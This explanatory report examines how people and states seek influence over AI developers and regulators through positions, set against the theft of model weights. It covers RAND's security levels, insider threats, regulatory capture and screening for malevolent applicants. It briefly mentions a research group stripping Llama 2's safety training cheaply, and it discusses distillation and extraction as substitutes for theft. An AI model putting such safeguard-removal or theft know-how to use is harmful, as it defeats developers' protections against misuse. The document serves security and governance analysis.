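# Gaining Influence over AI Development through Positions in AI Companies and Government

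## What does it mean to seek influence over AI through a position?

People and states can gain influence over the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by holding positions in the companies that build it and in the public bodies that oversee it. A company director can vote on who runs the firm, an engineer can adjust how a system behaves, and an official can decide what tests it undergoes. These positions matter more in AI than in most industries because a few companies build the most capable systems, and a few people in each make the decisions with the widest effects.

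These companies build AI models, programs that take in text, images or other data and produce a response. Engineers train a model rather than writing out the rules by which it responds. They run enormous quantities of data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure nudges each number until the outputs improve. The resulting numbers are the model weights. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, which is why companies guard the weights.

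A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) or Google. California's legislators needed a definition that a court could apply, so they based it on computing power. In AGORA's text of the act, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later modifications as well as the original run. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips working together would need about four months. Few organisations can pay for that much computing. A fixed threshold will become outdated as computers get cheaper, so a state department must reconsider the definition by January 2027 and every year afterwards.

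### The decisions that shape a model

Four decisions do most of the shaping: what to train and when, what behaviour to train in, who gets access, and when to release.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from a vast body of data. Someone has to decide how large the run will be, what data it will use and when it will begin. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)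 quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had made a similar choice in August, when it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back the largest run of that kind it had planned, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Both companies present the delays as their own decisions.

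A freshly pretrained model imitates its data and has no consistent way of behaving. Developers give it one by training it on examples of the behaviour they want and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure favours some attempts over others. Whoever picks the examples and writes the scoring rules influences which requests the model refuses, how it handles political questions, and whose instructions it follows when a user, a business customer and the developer want different things. Outsiders see little of this process. They learn when a model is released, but a few engineers may be the only people who know that a scoring rule has changed.

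Access to a model comes in degrees. Some employees can reach the weights, more can use an unreleased model, and outside testers or favoured customers may get it before the public does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logs and approval by several people among the protections on OpenAI's model weights. Anthropic (2026) has published a plan from 2024 for vetting partners whose work needs looser safeguards than the public version has. The company would judge whether each partner was trustworthy and whether the intended use was beneficial. A person who makes these judgements could favour a friend or shut out a rival.

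Release, or deployment, means letting outsiders use the model. The California act does not count sharing a model with people who mainly develop or evaluate it as deployment. A company can also use a model internally for some time before anyone else uses it. Internal use carries its own risks, and large developers in California must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from that use.

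### Who takes them, and who can overrule them

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, staff experts draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then usually make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and whether the development or release plans that depend on it go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors, are told afterwards. But they must explicitly approve the decision when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing Anthropic with other companies to argue that its models add little to an existing danger. The board also approves changes to the policy.

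OpenAI spreads the work more widely. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders that recommends safeguards, a leadership that approves or rejects the recommendations, and a Safety and Security Committee of the board that oversees the result. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports that the committee can halt a release. It quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The campaign has little reason to flatter the committee, which makes its concession that the committee has used its authority somewhat more credible.

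These rulebooks cover severe risks. Research teams and their managers, who are not on the board of directors, make most of the everyday choices about how a model behaves.

Public bodies can influence the same decisions from outside the companies, but their powers differ. California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Violations carry civil penalties, but developers do not need a state official's approval to release a model. The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can call on a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a developer that does not comply.

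The situation in Washington is less clear. The Commerce Department has a centre for testing AI models, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025, and renamed again in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House completed a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not made it public weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Although the framework was voluntary, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Both descriptions can be true, because a company may be legally free to skip a test but think it unwise to offend the government by doing so. It is also unclear who directs the testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report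 informally to a White House office. If they do, someone in that office may influence the testing without formal authority over it.

### Positions, and other routes to influence

A position is a formal role that gives its holder a say in decisions about AI, such as a board seat, an executive post, a research or security job, a public office or an official advisory post. An investor holds a position if the investment includes the right to appoint a director or veto certain transactions, but not if the investor merely owns a few shares.

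A position gives its holder a say in decisions, which lobbyists, donors and thieves lack. Lobbyists bring information and arguments to whoever decides, and that person can ignore them. A donor to a politician's campaign may hope for gratitude but gets no vote on the eventual rule. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model but has no part in what the company trains next. Hackers break in to steal or tamper, whereas the holder of a position came in with permission. Much of the difficulty comes from this permission, because an act that serves a hidden purpose may also be part of the holder's job.

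The categories can overlap. An employee can steal, and a company can pay for a post that it does not fill. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, describes how companies can pay for some government roles that have no public funding. The staffer then holds the position, and the company gains at most a sympathetic listener. The company may still benefit. One interviewee thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could also make for better law.

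### Revolving doors, conflicts of interest and capture

The revolving door is the movement of people between an industry and the public bodies that oversee or buy from it. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, had left to become a public policy executive at Microsoft. A move like this does not prove that the company influenced any government decision. Governments need people who understand the technology, and many of those people have worked for the companies that make it.

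A conflict of interest is a private stake or loyalty that could sway how someone carries out an official or fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act for another's benefit, such as a director's duty to a company). Suppose an official who tests AI models is assigned a model from a company in which she owns shares. She has a conflict as soon as she is assigned the model, even if she then hands it to a colleague, which lawyers call recusal, or grades it exactly as a stranger would. If she grades it herself, she may still break a rule, because conflict rules usually apply to the tie itself, however the person behaves. Anthropic applies such a rule to the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. It excludes anyone who has a financial interest in the company, or who is related to, romantically involved with or living with someone who works there. The company does not have to show that the person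 would have written a softer review.

Regulatory capture exists when a regulated industry's influence makes policy serve private interests over the public's. Wei and colleagues require both that the policy outcome go against the public interest and that industry influence produced it through a particular mechanism. Neither a bad rule that no company wanted nor a good rule that every company lobbied for therefore counts as capture. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms use regulation to keep newcomers out. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak or absent regulation.

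One weakness of the definition is that it depends on an agreed standard of the public interest. The experts proposed 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Two people could agree on every fact about a decision and still disagree about whether it shows capture.

A regulator can be captured without a conflict of interest that anyone could prosecute. Wei and colleagues' examples of "cultural capture" include a regulator who regularly plays golf with trade association executives and comes to share their views. If that regulator then drops a safety test that the public needed, both conditions for capture are met, even if the regulator owns no shares and has taken no gift or job offer.

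Experts disagree about how far capture has gone in AI. Most of the experts interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy had been captured at the time, while Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) want policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* mentions public officials who own equity in regulated companies as part of the evidence for the second view. Such holdings show that conflicts of interest exist, but not whether they changed a decision, and the researchers warn against inferring causation from attempts at capture.

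### Three ways of holding a position

A person who wants influence can hold a position openly and lawfully, lawfully but with an undisclosed interest, or as a covert agent.

People who hold a position openly disclose their relevant ties to those entitled to know, such as an employer, a board or an ethics office, and use only the powers that come with the post. They may well want to change what the organisation does. A researcher can join a developer because she thinks it moves too fast, and say so at the interview. A venture capitalist can take a board seat to protect an investment, as everybody expects. When Kolter's committee asked OpenAI to delay two models, it used a power the company had given it for that purpose.

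Someone with an undisclosed interest has been properly appointed and is entitled to make the decisions, but hides a stake or loyalty that colleagues would want to consider. It might be shares held in a relative's name, the promise of a later job, or a private commitment to a funder. Financial interests are easier to ask about than loyalties. Whether hiding the interest is illegal depends on the position. Many public officials must file financial disclosures, and knowingly filing a false one can be a crime, while a company engineer may have to disclose only what the employment contract requires.

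A covert agent takes or keeps a post on behalf of somebody else, such as a foreign intelligence service or a rival firm, and hides the relationship. The agent takes direction from outside, unlike a person who conceals a stake but decides alone. Some agents have the assignment when they join, while others join honestly and a handler later pays or threatens them. Companies treat the problem as part of insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access uses it against the organisation or for an outside party. OpenAI screens employees and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded what it calls "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, partly because it judged that too few employees could steal a model to change the level of risk much. This reasoning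 addresses theft but not what an insider could do with the ordinary powers of the job.

The great majority of people who work for AI developers, sit on their boards or regulate them do so for a salary, interesting work or a chance to serve the public, not as covert agents or to advance a hidden interest. Trying to shape the product or the policy is often part of their job. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation in policymaking "both inevitable and desirable", since regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. A past employer, a foreign passport or a strong opinion about AI is, on its own, very weak evidence that someone is hiding their purpose.

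## Why would someone who cannot get the weights want a position instead?

One argument for expecting people to seek these positions treats theft and employment as two routes to the same goal. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people and states want control over advanced AI.
2. The most direct way to get it is to copy a leading model's weights.
3. As developers improve their security, copying the weights becomes too hard.
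4. A position in an AI company or a government gives some of the same control.
5. So people who would have tried to steal the weights try to gain positions instead.

No source documents an actor who gave up on stealing weights and then sought a position instead, so this sequence is a hypothesis. The lack of a known case is weak evidence against it, because outsiders rarely learn of attempted thefts. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, interviewed experts for a study of how to protect weights. Many of those with a national security background said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone who switched from theft to applying for a job would also have no reason to announce it.

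### What each prize gives

Weights hold the result of everything that goes into training a model. A RAND study cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the director of the RAND centre that produced the study. Nevo said that a thief would still need computers, some machine-learning skill and perhaps details of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but considered these minor next to the cost of training a model from scratch.

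A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company can monitor what its customers ask and close their accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. The refusals a developer trains into a model don't offer much protection either. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the text of a February 2024 talk by a former Anthropic security employee, describes how the speaker's research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

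Someone with a position usually has none of this freedom. An engineer or director works alongside colleagues who can object, uses systems that record what people do, and can lose the job. But the position gives them influence over future models, the training process, and the company's rules, which a stolen copy does not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends largely on what its developers, and the societies that regulate them, decide to do.

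A public office can give someone even broader influence. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve too, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The officials who applied such a law would have a say over future models from every developer it covered. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, which would create a new kind of position. Anthropic has begun working with some.

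A position gives "some of the same control" only to people with certain aims. A board seat would be of little use to someone who wants a hacking tool that nobody monitors. Someone who wants a popular chatbot to describe a government more kindly would gain nothing from a private copy, because the public would go on using the original. The idea that people seek positions because they cannot get the weights fits this person better, but they might have preferred a position even if the weights were easy to steal.

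### How long a stolen copy stays ahead

A stolen copy of a model's weights does not improve when the developer releases a better model, and training it further takes more of the computers and expertise that the thief avoided needing by stealing it.

A stolen copy's advantage over free alternatives also shrinks. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and the lag roughly limits how long a stolen copy stays better than a free one. If open models catch up with a closed model *L* months after its release, and a thief copies it *t* months after release, the thief's lead lasts *L* − *t* months.

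Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. With a four-month lag, a thief who copied a closed model on its release day would be ahead of the open-weight models for four months, or for only two if the break-in took until two months after release.

Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking ability. The British government's AI Security Institute tests the same ability, and in July its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six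 months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. The difference may arise because public questions leak into training data and make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

These figures are averages, and a particular copy can stay ahead for longer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148.2, and its successor, released on 20 April, scores 151.6. By these scores, a copy of GPT-5 stolen on release day would still have beaten Kimi K2.5 more than five months later, but not its successor. The margins of error are several points wide, so the scores can't show exactly when an open-weight model overtook GPT-5.

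Stealing a model before its release would lengthen the lead, because *t* in the formula becomes negative. With a four-month lag, a thief who copied a model three months before release would be ahead for seven months. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that the most capable and potentially dangerous models probably operate inside companies, where outsiders see little of them.

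Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that stealing a model might advance an attacker by years. That is hard to reconcile with the current lags, at least for an attacker who can download the best open models, though it could become true again if the developers of those models stopped publishing weights. Nevo's stronger point is that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better model appears. A lead matters much less to someone planning a single attack than to a state competing for economic or military advantage.

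An employee's influence does not expire in the same way. An engineer who joined OpenAI when it released GPT-5 would have been there for GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by the end of the following April. The engineer would have had repeated chances to affect how these models turned out, though without controlling any of them.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether a developer can prevent the theft of its weights depends on who the attacker is. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee. It estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

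| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; crude attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year |
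| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states care about most |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At SL3 a company needs two independent layers of defence, each designed to hold even if the other fails completely. At SL4 it needs four, and at SL5 eight. At SL4, hardware must also limit how much data can leave the place where the company stores the weights. RAND tentatively suggests a yearly limit of 5 percent of the weights' size, so a hacker would need 20 years to send out a complete copy.

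RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Where developers stand in 2026

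The best available estimate is that frontier AI companies as a group are at about SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives this figure but cites no assessment to support it. It also notes that Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run, and a weaker form of the limit on outgoing data. In February 2024, the speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* guessed that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3. If both estimates are right, security has improved since then but would still not stop a capable state.

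Some of the lapses of 2026 did not require a capable state to exploit. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April, on the day Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model gives someone much less than copying its weights would, but the incident shows how access intended for one party can end up with another.

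Companies' own labels can mislead. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are a separate scale from RAND's, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures against both misuse and theft. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares ASL-4, the next level up, to SL5, and reports that Anthropic was then the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy described there. Outsiders cannot easily check how things stand now, because the public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out details that could help attackers.

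It is therefore reasonable to assume that security stops amateurs and many criminals from stealing the weights, but doubtful that it stops the most capable states. This weakens the argument for the actors who might seem most worrying. Those states probably have the patience and money to place people in companies, but they have less reason to do so as a substitute for theft while they can still steal weights. They could also try both at once.

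It could also take a long time for security to become strong enough that they have to seek a position instead of the weights. The 2024 talk cited RAND's work for an estimate that the research needed for SL5 would take up to five years, and included a guess that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much while its competitors did not would fall behind them.

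### Jobs as a route to the weights

The argument also assumes that people try theft before they seek a job. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a forum post, describes the opposite order, in which a malicious person first tries to join the organisation that holds the secrets, then turns to stealing them from outside if that fails. RAND likewise lists placing a candidate in a sensitive role among its 38 methods of theft. An investor can also help, for example by promoting a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, which is why SL4 includes vetting investors and others in positions of influence.

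Nevo uses a calculation to show why giving many employees access is dangerous. Suppose that a chief executive is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees who can read the weights. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one steals the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The 2 percent risk per employee is an illustration, not a measured rate, and real employees may be far more trustworthy. The calculation also assumes that anyone willing to steal the weights would succeed.

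Companies can make jobs less useful to thieves by limiting what employees can do with the weights. Under the SL3 measures, even authorised staff work through software that lets them use a model but makes its weights hard to copy. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Jobs can still give people useful information. For example, Anthropic shares the full version of its safety roadmap with all full-time employees.

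Better security against theft doesn't remove the ordinary powers of a job. An engineer who cannot copy the weights may still write the scoring rules for the next model, and a director can still vote on who runs the company. RAND's security levels cover only stealing, copying or mimicking the weights, and its study mostly excludes tampering with a model's behaviour. A company could reach SL5 and still need other ways to catch an employee who misuses legitimate authority, although some SL5 measures, such as close monitoring, would help with this too.

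This suggests a more modest argument. As companies protect their weights better, fewer people will be able to use a job to steal them, and more of a job's value to someone with hidden aims will come from the decisions it lets them make. This would be true even if nobody ever switched from trying to steal weights to seeking influence through a position.

### Cheaper substitutes for theft

Someone who wants to steal a model's abilities has easier options than building a career at an AI company. One is distillation, which means sending a model many questions and training a new model to imitate its answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, though the new model may be less capable than the original. The experts RAND consulted were more divided about extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers. Some thought it very easy, and others thought it obviously infeasible.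 Researchers have used this method to recover one component of several OpenAI models, which is far from a working copy.

Downloading an open-weight model is simpler still. AISI compared the cost of long runs in which models attempted a simulated attack on a company's network. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models. With GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that got as far as the older Claude model, it cost an estimated $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, cost $1.19 but made less progress. The safeguards on the open models barely hindered the tests. These models legally give someone who can wait a few months much of what stolen weights would.

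Better security should mostly push people who only want to use a powerful model towards distillation and models that are free to download. Positions should attract people who want to change what developers build or what governments allow, because neither distillation nor a download would let them do that.

### How often blocked offenders switch

Criminologists have for decades studied the similar question of what offenders do when the police or a property owner makes one crime harder. Offenders may move to another place, target or method, which researchers call displacement. Crime can also fall in places or against targets that the measure did not cover, which is called diffusion of benefits.

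In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier with measures such as locks, cameras and better street lighting. They found displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, when crime moved nearby, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

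The review is good evidence that not every blocked offender finds another way. But the 26 percent is a share of observations, not offenders, so it does not measure how likely a person who cannot steal the weights is to seek a job at an AI company. The crimes were mostly ordinary ones, and the easiest shifts to detect were to nearby streets or similar targets, so the studies could have missed someone who changed methods entirely, such as a burglar who took a job at a bank.

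Switching is also more likely for states than for burglars, because an intelligence service can pursue one target for years and pay specialists in several methods. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how Chinese hackers seeking the designs of the American F-35 fighter went after less secure companies on the project, then used that access to reach others. The hackers moved to easier targets, as the displacement theory predicts, but they continued to steal rather than switching to another method.

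Diffusion of benefits could plausibly occur in AI too. Several measures that protect weights, such as closer monitoring and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, could also make it harder to misuse a position. Tighter security against theft might therefore deter some covert applicants instead of attracting more of them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

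## Who might seek these positions, and can their motives be told apart?

People want influence over AI for reasons ranging from profit to a sense of duty, and one person can have several. Six groups have an obvious motive to seek these positions: investors, executives of rival companies, states, ideologues, people with malevolent personalities, and people who want to make AI safer.

Investors want the company to become more valuable. With a board seat or a veto, they can press for an earlier release, resist expensive safety work or help replace a chief executive, and they would normally explain this as protecting their investment. Nobody expects investors to hide that they want a profit, so this motive is the easiest to recognise.

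An executive of a rival company has more reason to hide their motives. A competitor could gain a great deal from knowing what a developer plans to train next, or from being able to delay it. The executive would probably talk about partnership or experience instead, and might be telling the truth, because AI companies sometimes buy from or invest in their competitors.

States may want to learn early what a model can do, to use it in their armed forces, or to have a popular chatbot describe them favorably. A developer's own government can ask for influence openly, citing national security. A foreign government could buy a stake through a state fund and call it an ordinary investment. It could also send a covert agent, who would give the same reasons for wanting the job as any other applicant.

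Ideologues want AI to obey or spread a set of religious, nationalist or political beliefs, and many would say so proudly. People with malevolent traits want power or admiration, or more rarely want to see others suffer, and they have good reason to claim a nobler aim. People who worry about AI's dangers seek positions to add tests, slow down risky training or write stricter laws, and they say they are trying to prevent a disaster.

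People with different motives can all claim to want safe AI, including a foreign agent, a narcissist and an investor who hopes strict rules will shut out competitors. Their stated reasons therefore do little to tell them apart.

### Do malevolent people reach power more often?

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that the personalities of powerful people are a cause for concern. They use four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Narcissism combines inflated self-importance with a need for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. Mild forms of these traits are common, but Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of very high levels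 of at least some of them.

Althaus and Baumann start with dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who killed millions and seem to have had these traits. They suggest that such people might reach the top more often than others, both because Machiavellian and narcissistic people tend to crave power and fame and because the traits may help them gain power. They conclude that people with these traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders.

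One objection is that ideology and political instability explain the atrocities better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideologies have probably had a much bigger effect on history, but they point out that leaders with similar beliefs have behaved very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev, for example, broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann also admit that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great damage, and that holding power may make people worse. They think there is only fairly weak evidence that malevolent leaders increase dangers such as war and extremism.

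*What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same traits, collects surveys relevant to whether such people are overrepresented. One of its main sources is a review by Sanz-García and colleagues that combined 16 samples, totaling 11,497 adults, to estimate how common psychopathy is.

| Group and test | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General population, all tests | 4.5 percent | 1.6 to 7.9 percent |
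| General population, strictest test | 1.2 percent | 0 to 3.7 percent |
| Certain professional groups, including managers and executives | 12.9 percent | not given in the essay |

The rate in the professional groups is almost three times the general rate, which fits Althaus and Baumann's claim. But the result depends heavily on the test. The strictest test gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, so it would miss a ruthless executive who has never broken the law. Other tests rely on self-descriptions, which people can falsify. Estimates of narcissism also depend on the definition used. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2 percent met one definition of narcissistic personality disorder, but only 1.0 percent did when every symptom had to cause distress or impairment.

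There is less evidence about leaders themselves. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits, but candidates differ from students in age and much else. Another study followed 1,526 people and found a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work. A third found that psychopaths in companies managed people poorly and got bad reviews from subordinates, while their own supervisors sometimes rated them highly. If this is typical, such people could win promotions that their subordinates would oppose.

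These studies make it plausible that people with dark traits are overrepresented among the powerful, but they don't show that such people are close to a majority. Even at 12.9 percent, about seven in eight people in those professions would not count as psychopaths. The essay lists the distribution of dark traits among AI developers and researchers as an open question.

### Would AI attract them in particular?

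Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, describes how a malevolent person could gain control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They could run a company that builds AGI, perhaps with information stolen from a competitor. They could also take control of AGI built by a well-meaning company, either by hacking it or by having authority over it. Buhler says this authority could come from being a decisive employee or from holding power in a political institution that can coerce the company.

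Buhler expects malevolent people to be more interested than others in gaining influence over AI. If they crave power more than most people do, and advanced AI offers a great deal of it, they should make up a larger share of those seeking this influence than of the general population. They may also be more eager to make their influence permanent by building an AI that pursues their values indefinitely. An altruistic developer would probably want later generations to be able to change course, and a merely careless one would have little reason to think about it. Buhler's historical example is the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop Egyptians worshipping any god but Aten. The old religion returned after his death, but an AI that outlasted its owner might prevent such a reversal.

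Buhler also gives several counter-arguments. Ordinary security and regulation would stop many malevolent people without anyone having to identify them. Careless developers could cause equally bad outcomes by accident. The scenarios are improbable, so people who dislike working on unlikely risks may prefer to work on something else. Publicising the scenarios could give someone the idea. Buhler also doubts that the Dark Tetrad is the right list of traits, because many dangerous people might score low on all four. Buhler is uncertain overall, and the counter-arguments may be as strong as the case itself.

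The argument also relies on Althaus and Baumann's cautious claim about leaders, so it adds no independent evidence that malevolent people seek power more often. It fits some positions better than others. Someone who craves admiration and authority might well want to run an AI company or a ministry, but would probably find little of either in a job checking training data.

### Could a personality test identify them?

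Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat. Employers and voters could use them somewhat as governments use security clearances. No such test exists. Most current tests are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever applicant can lie in both. Former colleagues' ratings are harder to manipulate, although a charming person may have fooled the colleagues too. Brain scans might one day be even harder to cheat, but using them would mean judging people by their brains instead of by what they have done.

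Even a fairly accurate test would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because malevolent applicants are rare. Suppose 1,000 people apply to an AI company and 10 of them are malevolent. The test catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, or 10 percent. Only 8 of the 107 people flagged, about 7 percent, are malevolent.

The same calculation works for other numbers. If *p* is the share of applicants who are malevolent, *c* the share of malevolent applicants the test catches, and *w* the share of other applicants it wrongly flags, then:

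share of flagged applicants who are malevolent = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

In the example, *p* is 0.01, *c* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.1. If *p* were 4.5 percent, the general estimate for psychopathy, about 27 percent of the flagged applicants would be malevolent. If it were 12.9 percent, the estimate for the professional groups, about 54 percent would be, so the test would still be wrong about nearly half of those it flagged.

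The test could still be useful. If the company rejected everyone the test flagged, 2 malevolent people would remain among 893 applicants, compared with 10 among 1,000 before. But it would also turn away 99 people who had done nothing wrong. An employer might accept that for a few exceptionally powerful posts, or treat a flag only as a reason for a closer background check. Rejecting everyone flagged would be much harder to justify for ordinary jobs.

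This assumes that the test catches 8 in 10 malevolent applicants. But they could learn to give the right answers, and the most dangerous are probably also the best at cheating. If the test caught only 1 in 10, only 1 of the 100 people it flagged would be malevolent. That is 1 percent, the same as among all applicants, so the employer would learn nothing from the result.

People can also misuse tests for dark traits. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely label political opponents as psychopaths, and a company could do the same to an employee who complained about safety. Even a perfect test would miss a kind and conscientious person who was working for a foreign state or sincerely believed in a terrible cause.

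### Fanatics and people with strong convictions

In later work with colleagues, Althaus turned from personality to ideological fanaticism. They define it as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800, and fanatical movements and governments were responsible for about 69 percent of the deaths from mass violence in that period.

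Those figures depend on many judgments about what caused each event, and Althaus and colleagues say they are not historians. They also leave out unintended deaths, such as those from most famines, arguing that intentional killings are a better guide to what people would do with very powerful technology. Leaving out these deaths is reasonable if the question is what fanatics want, but it makes carelessness look less dangerous than it has been.

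Althaus and colleagues also surveyed 1,084 people about punishment. Some respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent gave all three answers, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People can say such things in a survey without being willing to act on them, but the results suggest that alarming beliefs are not confined to people with a rare personality disorder.

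Followers of fanatical movements are hard to screen for because they are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. They may describe their motives honestly and still be dangerous. But strong conviction alone is a poor warning sign. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he rejected violence, sought allies across racial lines and was open to evidence. An employer or board can look for similar behaviour, such as admitting mistakes, working with opponents and accepting the loss of a vote.

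People who want AI made safer can become fanatical too. One reader of Althaus's work on fanaticism objected that concern for the very distant future could produce fanatics, since almost infinite stakes can seem to justify anything done now. Althaus agreed that this was a serious worry. This doesn't mean that most safety advocates are fanatics, but wanting to make AI safer doesn't guarantee that someone will act with restraint.

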